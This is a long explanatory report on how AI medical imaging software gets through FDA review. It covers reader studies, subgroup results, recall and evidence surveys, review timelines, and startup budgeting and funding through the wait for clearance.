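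Running the study is quick if the company prepared well. But if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 84% and the target was 85%, the company can't adjust the cutoff and run the same scans again, because it would be fitting the software to the test. It needs new scans and new reference readings, and collecting them can take longer than the FDA's review.

For a 510(k), the FDA would also like the company to run the predicate on the same scans. A company can do this with an earlier version of its own product, but a rival is unlikely to lend its software. If the company shows that its new version performs as well as the old one on the same data, it may not need another reader study. An established company can therefore update a detection product fairly cheaply, whereas a startup has to pay for a full set of studies on its first product.

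### The reader study

Reader studies usually have a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several clinicians read the same set of scans, once with the software and once without it.

A small example shows how researchers calculate the change in a reader's AUC. A radiologist rates four scans from 0 to 100 for how likely each is to show a bleed. She gives the two scans with bleeds 80 and 40, and the two healthy scans 50 and 10. Each scan with a bleed can be paired with each healthy scan, which makes four pairs. The scan with the bleed has the higher rating in three of them, so her AUC is 0.75. Some weeks later she rates the same scans with the software's marks on the screen and raises the 40 to 60. The scan with the bleed now has the higher rating in all four pairs, so her AUC is 1.0, a gain of 0.25.

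A real study does the same with hundreds of scans and several readers, then averages the gains. The confidence interval has to account for how much the result could change with other readers or other scans. If the whole interval lies above zero, the company can say the software improves reading. Typical gains are far smaller than 0.25, so the study needs enough readers and scans to detect them.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee better care. Suppose the radiologist in the example calls a neurosurgeon only when she rates a scan 70 or higher. In both sessions she would call about only one of the two bleeds, so her sensitivity would stay at 50%. The FDA therefore recommends reporting an ROC measure along with sensitivity and specificity calculated from the readers' actual decisions, such as whether to call a patient back, instead of from their ratings.

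Readers may remember scans, so the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. In a crossover design, each reader sees half the scans with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second, so that practice or tiredness affects both conditions equally. If the product shows its marks only after the radiologist has finished a first reading, the company can collect both readings in one sitting. But a reader who knows that help is coming may put less effort into the first reading, which makes the software look better than it is.

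Reader studies in this field typically use case sets enriched with positive cases and leave long gaps between readings of the same case. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography* reports a study in which 12 readers each read 100 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, for 2,400 readings. Cancer was present in 50 of the 200 breasts, compared with well under 1% in screening.

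*Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes a smaller study of software that flags tears in the wall of the aorta. Three radiologists, with nine, five and two years of experience, read every scan twice, a month apart. The first time, they read the scans in random order. The second time, the software moved suspicious scans to the top of the list. With only three readers, one unusually fast or careful person can change the result.

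Finding readers takes a long time because they must resemble the product's intended users and can't be the same experts who set the ground truth. The company then has to train them on the software and the rating scale. The bleed startup burns about $460,000 during the four-week gap alone.

Reader studies often show little benefit from the software because radiologists already do well without it. If the scans are easy, they find nearly everything unaided. Harder scans leave more room for improvement, but the results are then less representative of ordinary work. Radiologists also behave differently in a study. They may notice that a quarter of the scans are abnormal and search harder than they would at work, and they know that no patient will suffer from a mistake.

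### Results for subgroups

A good average can hide poor results for some patients, so the FDA wants an estimate of accuracy in each important group. The company needs to prove its claim separately for a group only if it wants to advertise a result for that group.

Performance estimates for small groups of patients are imprecise. In the embolism study, the software found 94.4% of clots in outpatients under 40, but with only 18 such patients, the confidence interval ran from about 82% to 100%. Companies often discover that a group is too small only after the data set is finished, when they break it down and find, for example, only a handful of scans from one manufacturer. They then have to go back to the hospitals for more scans or accept a narrower label.

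How well software detects a disease can depend more on the type of disease than on the patient's age or sex. Mansuri and colleagues found that the embolism software's sensitivity was similar in women (87.1%) and men (86.4%). But it was 99.3% for saddle emboli, large clots lodged where the main lung artery divides, and 72.9% for clots in the smallest branches that radiologists report. According to the researchers, the FDA's public summary for the product gave no results by clot location, so a hospital could not have learned this before buying.

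### What cleared devices actually had

Several teams have reviewed the FDA's public summaries for the evidence behind the devices it authorized. Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed radiology devices authorized up to June 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered all specialties, though about three quarters of their devices were in radiology. Almarie and colleagues looked only at 2024.

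| Survey | Devices | Evidence in the public summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 radiology devices with documents, 1995 to June 2024 | 33 (5%) had prospective testing, 56 (8%) a human in the loop and 208 (29%) clinical testing |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices, 1995 to July 2023 | Median sample of 300 among the 323 that gave a size; 6 randomized trials among the 368 that gave a design |
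| Windecker and colleagues | 903 devices, to August 2024 | 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study, 218 (24%) said there was none and 180 (20%) didn't say |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices, 2024 | 49 (29%) gave both sensitivity and specificity; 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity |

The median sample of 300 is small compared with the worked example, which needed 363 cancers in addition to healthy women. The middle half of the samples ran from 135 to 700. The typical device had used four sites, among the 127 whose summaries gave the number. Windecker and colleagues found 505 clinical studies, of which only 12 were randomized trials and 41 were prospective without randomization, while 259 summaries didn't describe the design. Only 145 of the 505 broke down their data by sex and 117 by age.

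These figures probably make the evidence look weaker than it was. The researchers could read only what the FDA published, and a company may have submitted far more than its summary mentions. The teams also seem to have defined clinical testing differently, which would help explain why one found it for 29% of devices and another for 56%. A low share of devices tested with a human in the loop isn't proof of negligence, since triage and measurement software often needs only a standalone test. The 717 radiology devices also include scanners and image-processing tools that don't diagnose anything.

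Reporting has improved in some respects. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of devices cleared since 2021 had results for demographic subgroups, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones.

### The argument for asking more

Critics of the current requirements can point to software that does worse in use than in its FDA application. A recent example is Aidoc's embolism software, which had a sensitivity of 94.9% on the 499 cases in its 510(k). When Mansuri and colleagues tested it on 30,678 scans from 17 facilities in one academic health system, its sensitivity was 86.8%. It missed clots in about 430 patients, while about 170 misses would be expected at the sensitivity reported in the application. The sensitivity of a second Aidoc product, which looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons, fell from 89.7% to 73.5%.

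The comparison is not quite fair. The hospitals may have run a different version of the software. Specificity was 99.1%, higher than at clearance, so part of the loss in sensitivity may come from a stricter cutoff, which misses more clots but raises fewer false alarms. The reference answers came from radiologists' reports, which a language model sorted with 97% accuracy. If the software flagged a real clot that the radiologist had overlooked, it counted as a false alarm. The researchers also excluded nearly a quarter of the scans, which ordinary use would include, because the report was uncertain or the image quality was poor.

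Mansuri and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-authorized embolism software that found a smaller loss. Sensitivity fell from 91% in the developers' own validation to 89% elsewhere, and specificity fell from 94% to 88%. For a triage product, the small drop in sensitivity may not matter much, but the extra false alarms interrupt radiologists throughout the day.

Critics also cite recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation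 had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as company type and medical specialty.

The 43% share of early recalls is inflated because the FDA cleared many of these devices only recently, so any later recalls haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective testing, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance might suit a startup better than a larger study before clearance, since the company could earn money while it collected the data. Its investors would have to accept that the product might lose its clearance just as sales began to grow.

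*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes the broader complaint that companies have tested hardly any cleared devices for their effect on patients' health. Reading scans more accurately doesn't always help patients. For example, software that finds many tiny clots could lead doctors to give blood thinners to people who would have been fine without them.

### The argument for asking less

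A newer recall study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to people who think the FDA already demands too much of software. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. Hardware made a bigger difference to the recall rate than clinical testing did. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of standalone software, the kind that most imaging startups sell. The gap between devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and those with one (2.6%) seems to favor more testing, but it was smaller.

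When Ren and colleagues took hardware and other features into account, most of the apparent benefit of clinical studies disappeared. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost entirely. Hardware may also partly explain the results of Lee and colleagues. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and many of those companies presumably sell scanners. Their model adjusted for company type but not for whether the product included hardware.

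Reported injuries are also rare. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for the 691 devices they studied, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These low numbers are weak evidence of safety because a radiologist who overlooks a clot that the software also missed has no reason to file a report and may never learn of the clot.

The better argument against longer testing is that patients go without the software while a company gathers more evidence. Mansuri and colleagues cite a study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for unexpected lung clots from 80.0% to 96.2%. In their own data, software for the same task caught only 73.5% of such clots on its own. Software that misses more clots than radiologists do can still help them if it catches different ones, so a fall in standalone sensitivity at a new hospital doesn't mean that patients are worse off with the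 software than without it. If the benefit is anywhere near the gain in the cited study, a year of extra testing would leave many clots unfound.

The extra evidence would be harder to collect for some diseases than for others. A prospective test of embolism triage would need about 3,400 scans to collect its 363 positive cases, and the health system in the embolism study produces that many usable scans in under three months. A startup could plausibly manage this if the hospitals signed quickly. The same requirement for screening mammography would mean 72,600 exams and a long wait to learn which women had cancer, which would effectively shut out most startups.

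## Getting through the review

Once the studies are finished, the company files its application and waits. The wait depends on how quickly the FDA works and how quickly the company can answer the FDA's questions. Nearly all imaging software goes through a 510(k), which has the shortest time limits. De Novo requests and PMAs follow a similar but slower process.

### From filing to the first questions

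According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, companies must file nearly all 510(k)s electronically, using the eSTAR template. Once FDA staff confirm that the company has paid the fee and sent a valid file, they send an acknowledgement letter with a number such as K253818, for the 3,818th application of 2025. The number shows only that the FDA received the application, so an investor who sees one in a pitch deck can't assume the product has been cleared.

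Within about 15 days, staff check whether the application is complete. If something is missing, they put it on hold, and the review clock starts only when a complete version arrives. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that 21% of all 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2023 failed this check on the first try. The share fell to 5% in fiscal 2024, when the FDA made the template compulsory. In the radiology office, which reviews scanners as well as software, it fell from 8.5% to 2.6%.

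A lead reviewer then studies the application and has to contact the company by day 60. If the remaining problems are small, the reviewer settles them by phone and email while the clock keeps running. If they are larger, the FDA sends a request for additional information. The startup with software for brain bleeds might learn that its summary doesn't show how the expert panel settled disagreements, which it can fix in an afternoon. It might also learn that its test set has only 12 bleeds from one manufacturer's scanners, which would take longer to fix.

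### How a hold works

When the FDA requests additional information, its review clock stops that day and restarts only when the company has answered every point. In its guidance on the review clock, the FDA (2022) gives companies up to 180 days to reply, with no extensions, although the regulation mentions only 30. If even one question is still open on day 180, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn, and the company has to file a new one.

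The FDA and the company can arrive at very different lengths for the same review. "FDA days" are the calendar days on which the agency has the application under review. Total time to decision also includes the days the company spends answering the agency's questions.

Suppose the bleed startup files a complete application and receives a request for additional information on day 58. It needs 120 days to get more scans from two hospitals, have the panel read them, and rerun the test. It replies on day 178, and the FDA clears the software 31 days later. The agency has used 89 FDA days and met its 90-day goal. The startup has waited 209 days and spent about $3.4 million, compared with about $1.5 million if the FDA had cleared the software on day 89 without a hold.

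Most imaging companies should expect the FDA to put their application on hold while it waits for additional information. Radiology applications filed in fiscal 2025 went through an average of 1.82 review cycles. A cycle ends whenever the FDA requests additional information, so about four in five of these applications received a request. The share for all devices was lower, about two thirds (1,976 of 2,989), according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

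The same radiology applications spent an average of 78 days with the FDA and 72 with the applicant. Not every application had a hold, so if holds account for all of the applicants' time, the average hold lasted about 88 days. A hold that long would cost the bleed startup roughly $1.4 million.

Either side can be at fault for a hold, so you can't tell who caused a delay from the split between the FDA's 78 days and the company's 72. A company may have filed too early because its investors wanted to see an application, or a reviewer may have asked for something the law doesn't require. The FDA has promised to explain the basis for each problem it raises. Its auditors found an explanation for 87% of the problems in a sample of fiscal 2024 letters, above the goal of 80%.

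The 90-day goal also gives a busy reviewer some reason to request more information, because the request stops the clock. A reviewer who still has doubts on day 58 can send a request, or try to resolve everything in the remaining 32 days and risk missing the goal. The published figures can't show how often this affects the decision.

### The decision

If the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to its predicate, the company can start selling it. The FDA can refuse if the device doesn't match a predicate or if the test data are inconclusive. If the FDA has not decided by FDA day 100, it has to tell the company what is delaying the decision and when it expects to finish.

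Outright refusals are rare in radiology. The FDA accepted 455 radiology 510(k)s for review from fiscal 2024 and has now closed all of them. It cleared 411 and found 11 not substantially equivalent. Applicants withdrew another 24, and the FDA deleted nine because the applicants did not send a complete answer in time. About one application in ten ended without a clearance, although some of those companies probably filed again.

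Harrison.ai's triage software Annalise Enterprise got through review fairly quickly. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on November 28, 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on March 3, 2026. By the end of June, the radiology office had decided 152 applications filed in the same fiscal year, all within 90 FDA days, which exclude time when a review is on hold. The Annalise Enterprise review was therefore almost certainly on hold for at least five days, probably while Harrison.ai answered questions.

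### How long reviews take

Studies of review times use either medians or averages, which can differ a lot. The median is the time by which half of the devices had their decision. A few extremely slow cases can raise the average considerably but hardly affect the median.

Almarie and colleagues calculated a median review time of 162 days for all the AI devices authorized in 2024. The median was 151 days for 510(k)s, 372 for De Novos and 146 for radiology devices. The middle half of all the devices took between 106 and 230 days, and the full range was 23 to 887. American companies had a median of 172 days and foreign ones 151, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

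*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covered 952 AI devices authorized from 1995 to 2024. The median review time was 134 days for 510(k)s, 264 for De Novos and 127 for radiology devices. The PMA median of 349 days comes from only four devices.

The financial firm BTIG analyzed FDA data on devices of all kinds and found that 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026 took an average of about 156 days, seven or eight days longer than a year earlier (MedTech Dive, 2026). PMAs took an average of almost 599 days, up from about 402.

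| Devices | Measure | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorized in 2024 | Median days | 151 | 372 | No devices |
| AI devices authorized 1995 to 2024 | Median days | 134 | 264 | 349 |
| All devices filed in fiscal 2024 | Average days | 144 | 248 | 320 |
| All devices authorized January to June 2026 | Average days | 156 | Not reported | 599 |

The fiscal 2024 figures come from the FDA's quarterly data and cover applications that companies filed that year. They include both refusals and authorizations, and the PMA figure leaves out the few cases that went to an advisory panel.

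According to BTIG, a few outliers raised the average PMA approval time for 2026. The FDA approved only 23 devices by this route in those six months. If 20 of them had taken 400 days each and the other three about 1,925 days each, the average would be 599 days but the median would be 400. BTIG's average is therefore a poor forecast for a company about to file a PMA.

In the FDA's data on radiology 510(k) applications filed in fiscal 2024, 40% of those decided took 114 days or less, and 60% took 156 or less. The median is therefore between 114 and 156 days, which is consistent with the 146 days that Almarie and colleagues found. The slowest fifth took more than 219 days. A founder who budgets for the median has about an even chance of running late, so 220 days is a safer assumption.

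These times cover only applications that reached a decision, so they leave out companies that gave up during a hold. They also include updates to products already on the market, which an experienced company can often get through review faster than a startup can with its first product.

### De Novo and PMA reviews

The FDA's goal is to decide a De Novo request within 150 days, not counting time on hold. With a full 180-day hold, a request can take 330 days and still meet the goal. Requests filed in fiscal 2024 took an average of 248 days, with the time split almost evenly between the FDA and the applicants. Requests filed in fiscal 2009 took an average of 651 days. Reviews later sped up, then slowed again during the pandemic, when the FDA gave priority to emergency products and allowed applicants longer holds.

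AI devices that received De Novo grants in 2024 took a median of 372 days, longer than the 330 that the rules seem to allow. The pandemic backlog may explain some of the delay. The completeness check may also contribute, since 30% of De Novo requests failed it on the first try in fiscal 2023. FDA days exclude the time a company spends fixing an incomplete request, but a count from the original filing date would include it.

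The risk of failure matters at least as much as the wait. Of the 72 De Novo requests from fiscal 2024 that the FDA accepted for review, it granted 29, or 40%. It declined 18 and deleted 12 because the applicants didn't respond in time. Applicants withdrew the other 13. These figures cover all kinds of devices, and imaging software may do better or worse. Still, a startup that chooses a De Novo over a 510(k) faces a longer review and probably a much lower chance of success.

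For a PMA, the FDA aims to decide within 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults an advisory panel. It can meet that goal with a letter calling the application "approvable" or "not approvable", and the company may then need many more months to get an approval. About 13% of the fiscal 2024 decisions made without a panel were "not approvable". Counting these letters as decisions probably explains part of the gap between the 320-day average in the FDA's data and BTIG's much longer times to approval. Few imaging startups will face this delay, since the radiology office had no new PMAs under review from fiscal 2025.

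### The FDA's goals

The FDA agrees to meet performance goals in exchange for the fees companies pay. The current goals run through September 2027, and the agency and the industry have proposed a new set for 2028 to 2032.

| Goal | Target for fiscal 2027 | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k): first substantive contact within 60 days | 95% | 96% for fiscal 2024, 97% for 2025 |
| 510(k): decision within 90 FDA days | 95% | 99% for fiscal 2024, 98% for 2025 so far |
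| De Novo: decision within 150 FDA days | 90% | 99% for fiscal 2024, 92% for 2025 so far |
| PMA without a panel: decision within 180 FDA days | 90% | 97% for fiscal 2024, 97% for 2025 so far |
| 510(k): average total time | 108 to 112 days | 139 days for fiscal 2024, against a target of 124 |
| PMA: average total time | 270 to 285 days | 302 days for fiscal 2023, against a target of 290 |

The FDA nearly always meets the goals that count only its own days. It has missed targets for total time, which it shares with the industry. The FDA attributes the 510(k) miss to applications on hold. The previous year, it met the 128-day target with 127 days, but it calculated that figure by a different method. By the usual method, the average was 147 days in fiscal 2022 and 139 in fiscal 2020, so total time has changed little. The PMA result is a three-year average that includes two years of the pandemic.

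The 510(k) target has become stricter, and the FDA and the industry seem likely to miss it again. Fiscal 2025 applications have averaged 141 days so far, against a target of 112. If companies don't respond faster, the FDA would have to cut its own time from about 76 days to 47 to meet the target.

### Staff cuts and the government shutdown

The FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and is now trying to hire more than 2,000 people. MedTech Dive has reported that the remaining staff at the device center have heavy workloads and that people continue to leave. A federal hiring freeze also left the device program four hires short of its goal of 83 that year.

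The number of people reviewing devices seems to have fallen much less than the headline figure suggests. The office that evaluates devices used the equivalent of about 1,197 full-time staff on this program in fiscal 2024 and 1,176 in fiscal 2025, a fall of less than 2%. That count may understate the loss, because people who left mid-year still count for the months they worked. Company fees paid for 81% of that staff time in 2025, up from 73% a year earlier.

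The average total time for radiology 510(k)s rose from 142 days for applications filed in fiscal 2024 to 150 days for those filed in fiscal 2025. The FDA's share of the time grew by three days and the applicants' share by five. The cuts probably explain little of this increase, because the average had also risen by seven days the year before they happened. Companies also filed 12% more 510(k)s of all kinds in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024.

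The cuts could have harmed reviews in ways that these averages don't show. For example, experienced reviewers may have left, and their replacements may ask for information that a specialist wouldn't need. The average number of review cycles for radiology applications rose from 1.76 to 1.82, but the change is too small to prove anything. The FDA has kept up fairly well with requests for advice before filing. It received 4,502 of these pre-submissions in fiscal 2025, 26% more than the average of the previous five years, and answered 97% on time.

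The government shutdown, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, affected new applications more than pending ones. Without a budget for the new fiscal year, the FDA couldn't collect that year's fees, so it couldn't accept new applications that required one. Reviewers could continue with applications that companies had already paid for. A startup that was ready to file on October 1 lost six weeks, which would have cost the bleed startup about $700,000.

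Companies seem to have filed around half of the missing applications by the summer. The FDA received 2,781 510(k)s between October 2025 and June 2026, about 7% fewer than at the previous year's pace. Losing six weeks of applications would have meant about 15% fewer. Radiology had almost caught up, with 372 applications, about 2% below the earlier pace. Some companies may also have filed early, in September, to avoid the higher fees that started in October.

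### How much of the wait is the FDA's

FDA review takes around five months for most imaging software, and few 510(k)s take longer than nine months. A company that says it waited years for the FDA probably used the De Novo or PMA pathway, filed more than once, or is counting the planning and studies it did before filing.

Even a much faster FDA review would save a 510(k) applicant only limited time and money. If the FDA halved the 78 days it spends on an average radiology application, the bleed startup would get its decision 39 days sooner and save about $640,000. That is a little over a month of runway, which could rescue a company closing a funding round but not one that still needs a year to find customers.

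Of the 455 radiology 510(k) applications from fiscal 2024, 33 (about 7%) were withdrawn or deleted. No more than 33 companies could therefore have run out of money during review, and some of those applicants must have had other reasons to stop.

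## Paying for the wait

The damage a slow FDA decision does to a company depends on its monthly spending, when its investors pay, and what it can show them in the meantime.

### Why the costs don't stop

Salaries make up an estimated 55 to 70% of what an AI device company spends before its first clearance, according to Innolitics' *How much money should an AI SaMD company raise?* (2026), where "SaMD" means software as a medical device. If a reviewer puts the application on hold until more scans arrive, the software engineers may have little to do for three months. The company still pays them because it would struggle to replace them later.

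A small company also needs many kinds of experts, each for a short time. Innolitics' *How many people should I hire* puts a first 510(k) at about 42 person-months of specialized work across eleven roles, an average of less than four months per role, and a De Novo at about 75 person-months. A company that hired one person for each of the eleven roles and kept them all for 27 months would pay for almost 300 person-months. Those people would also do other useful work, so the comparison exaggerates the waste. But a startup with a single product has few other projects for idle staff, so waiting is more expensive for it than for a large manufacturer.

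### A 30-month budget

A hypothetical imaging startup with $12 million in the bank and spending of $400,000 a month can operate for 30 months. It allows 12 months to gather data and build the model, 4 for FDA feedback, 6 for the study and 5 for a 510(k) review. On that schedule, the FDA's decision arrives in month 27, when the startup has $1.2 million left.

If the startup has no predicate and needs a De Novo, which takes 12 months to review, the decision arrives in month 34. That is four months after the money runs out, and the startup is $1.6 million short. A second four-month round of FDA feedback would move the decision to month 38 and increase the shortfall to $3.2 million.

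The amounts of money and the times for data, model and study are illustrative, but they are not far from what real companies report. The two review times are close to the 2024 medians for AI devices, and four months is about what a pre-submission takes if the company waits for agreed minutes. The $12 million equals the median US digital health deal in 2025, according to Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*. Innolitics found that the leaner AI device companies raised a median of $11.0 million before their first clearance and took a median of 25.7 months to get it, which implies about $430,000 a month.

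Changing one input at a time shows how much each can hurt:

| Change to the plan | Decision arrives | Cash at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None (510(k) route) | Month 27 | $1.2 million left |
| 510(k) review takes 7 months instead of 5 | Month 29 | $0.4 million left |
| Second round of FDA feedback | Month 31 | $0.4 million short |
| Data and model take 18 months instead of 12 | Month 33 | $1.2 million short |
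| Study fails and the company repeats it | Month 33 | $1.2 million short |
| Spending is $500,000 a month | Month 27 | $1.5 million short |
| De Novo route | Month 34 | $1.6 million short |

Apart from a startup's initial cash, monthly spending matters most because the startup incurs it in every month of the plan. Spending 25% more than planned adds $2.7 million to the cost of the 510(k) route: $1.2 million in the data and model stage, $600,000 in the study, $500,000 in the review and $400,000 in the feedback stage. Taking 25% longer at every stage would add the same amount.

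The biggest single jump in the table comes from the route. An ordinary 510(k) review that runs two months late doesn't sink this company.

The De Novo case also shows why it is hard to blame one party for a closure. The startup fails because the FDA takes 12 months to review its software. But it would also have survived if it had built its model in eight months instead of 12, because four fewer months of spending would have saved $1.6 million, just enough to keep it open.

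The startup can cut its spending to make its money last until the decision, but the later it starts, the deeper the cut must be. If it knows from the first day that it needs a De Novo, it can spend an average of $353,000 a month, a cut of 12%. If it starts cutting only when it files, in month 22, it has $3.2 million to last 12 months and must cut by a third. If it starts in month 28, it has $800,000 for the last six months and must cut by two thirds, probably while the reviewer is still sending questions.

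Few plans leave much room for delay. Innolitics' model budget for an $11.0 million program includes a $550,000 buffer for cloud computing, legal costs, data delays and FDA questions. At $430,000 a month, that covers less than six weeks of spending.

### Raising money before the decision

Investors usually fund a startup in stages so that they can stop if the product fails. Some also split a single round, paying part at signing and the rest when the company reaches a milestone, which can shorten the runway a good deal. Suppose the startup's $12 million comes as $9 million at signing and $3 million when it files with the FDA. The first payment lasts 22.5 months, and the startup plans to file in month 22. If a second round of FDA feedback moved the filing to month 26, the startup would run out of cash in the middle of its study, before it could collect the other $3 million. With all the money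 up front and the same delay, it would have run out one month before the FDA's decision.

If raising a round takes six months, the startup would have to begin its next one by month 24, even with all its money in the bank. That is three months before the decision on the 510(k) route and ten months before it on the De Novo route, and a careful investor will know that many De Novo requests fail.

Investors tend to offer worse terms as a startup's cash runs down. An investor who waits a month loses little and may learn something, while the company loses $400,000 and has fewer alternatives. If a startup needs $6 million and has a year of cash left, it might persuade investors that it is worth $24 million before their money goes in, which would give them 6 ÷ (24 + 6), or 20%, of the company. With three months left and one interested investor, the value might be $9 million, and the same $6 million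 would buy 40%. Carta's *How healthcare AI led a 'paradigm shift'* reports that healthcare companies sold a median of 22% in their Series A, usually the first large round, in late 2024.

Founders often ask their existing investors for a bridge, a small sum meant to last until the next milestone. PitchBook's *The Medtech VC Paradox* (2025) reports that late-stage investors can justify this more easily than early ones, because seed investors wait much longer for a return. It also describes a smaller supply of young companies, as more money goes into fewer late-stage deals.

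Funding for digital health as a whole is growing but concentrated. US digital health startups raised $14.2 billion in 2025, $3.7 billion more than in 2024, in 5% fewer deals. The average deal was $29.3 million, more than twice the median. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) reports another $7.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when the median deal rose to $14 million.

Imaging AI went through a similar change earlier. Radiology Business' *Investors pour $5B into imaging AI* reported that the average deal grew from $8 million in 2020 to $28 million in 2023. The market research firm Signify Research (2024) had recorded only five deals that year when it warned that companies running low on cash might be apprehensive about trying to raise more. This trend benefits companies that already have clearance and some customers, but a company that needs another $2 million to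 finish a review may find that active investors prefer to write larger checks to companies that have finished theirs.

### The software gets older

In the 30-month budget, the startup has to freeze its model by month 16, when the study begins, so the version it is allowed to sell is at least 11 months old on the 510(k) route and 18 months old on the De Novo route.

While a startup waits for FDA review, hospitals buy new scanners, patients change, and competitors train on more data. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) describes how a locked model can lose accuracy when practice changes. A rival that starts a year later can use a better general-purpose network and still launch at about the same time if it has a predicate and the first company doesn't. The first company could retrain its model during the review, but it would have to test the new version and agree with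 the FDA on how to get it authorized. Most startups can't afford to run both versions at once.

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review mainly of EU rules, points out that a longer assessment also leaves fewer years of patent-protected sales, because a patent's term runs from its filing date. This probably matters less for imaging software than for implants, since an AI model tends to become outdated long before a patent expires.

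### The price of going first

The first company to take a device type through De Novo review pays to define a category that later companies can cite. In the 30-month budget, a later company's 510(k) review takes seven months less than the first company's De Novo review and saves $2.8 million.

The best measurement of this penalty concerns high-risk devices. Stern's 2014 Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA approved through the PMA route. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, such as silicone breast implants, and these devices fell into 249 codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved that first device, which left 342 devices. She adjusted for the company, its past approvals, the medical specialty,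 the year and whether the FDA had expedited the review.

The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 9.8 months. She found no significant delay for the second device or later ones. For drugs she found the reverse, with each later entrant waiting about 2% longer than the one before. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same 7.2 months.

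Stern's evidence suggests that the delay comes from being first in a new product code rather than from unfamiliar technology. She grouped heart devices by function, with all stents in one group and all implantable defibrillators in another. The first device in a new product code took 5 to 7 months longer, even when the FDA already knew the technology from an earlier code. Once she accounted for that, being the first device with a given function made no clear difference.

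Review times fell after the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain. For drug-releasing stents, the average went from 15.4 months to 8.8. When Stern matched devices covered by new guidance with similar ones that weren't, the reduction was about 6 months, or 41%. The FDA may have chosen to write guidance for products it was already getting faster at reviewing, and matching can't fully rule that out. If her reading is right, the first company to file waits longer mostly because the FDA hasn't decided what it wants to see. A company that files generative AI software before the FDA publishes its planned guidance is likely to be in that position.

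Stern also estimated that the 7.2-month delay costs about $6.7 million. She assumed that bringing a high-risk device to market costs $94 million and that having that money tied up costs 11.5% a year. The estimate overstates the cost of capital by treating the whole $94 million as spent before the delay starts, but it leaves out salaries during the extra months. But the pioneer had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, which probably made the wait worthwhile for some companies.

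The 847 devices Stern studied were all high-risk, unlike most imaging software, and only 28 were in radiology. She included only devices that the FDA approved, so her data leave out companies that gave up. She measured review time from the application, which excludes the earlier meetings where a pioneer probably spends extra time. Among AI devices authorized in 2024, the gap between the De Novo and 510(k) medians was also about seven months, but the similarity is partly a coincidence, because that gap compares two review routes and Stern compared devices within one.

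Stern expected the penalty to discourage companies with little money from going first, and the evidence suggests that it does but isn't conclusive. Among makers of heart devices, small independent companies made up 17% of pioneers and 23% of followers by her broadest definition, a gap that chance could easily explain. Two stricter definitions gave wider gaps (10% against 19%, and 7% against 14%), but their statistical significance was borderline. The pattern looks different for moderate-risk devices, where small businesses submit most De Novo requests. Small businesses may have more new ideas, or large companies may prefer to buy a pioneer after the FDA has decided.

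In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules. When it moved a type of device from class III to class II, patent filings and FDA submissions roughly tripled compared with similar types whose rules hadn't changed, and the number of new companies entering rose about tenfold. Small and inexperienced companies gained the most. He found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. His explanation for the growth is partly financial, because a company whose approval costs exceed its own assets has to pay for outside funding. His cases are established products, such as soft contact lenses, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of AI. But they do suggest that approval costs keep some companies from starting, and those companies aren't counted as failures.

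### What it costs to get a device authorized

The three main estimates of total cost measure different things, and each comes from an interested party or relies on a narrow sample. The best known is from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010). *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) models costs for high-risk devices that treat disease. Only Innolitics' benchmark is about AI.

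| Estimate | Cost | Who was behind it | How they chose the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makower and colleagues | Average of $31 million to a 510(k) and $94 million to a PMA | Device industry and venture capital associations, and several firms | 204 companies that volunteered, reached through trade groups and venture investors |
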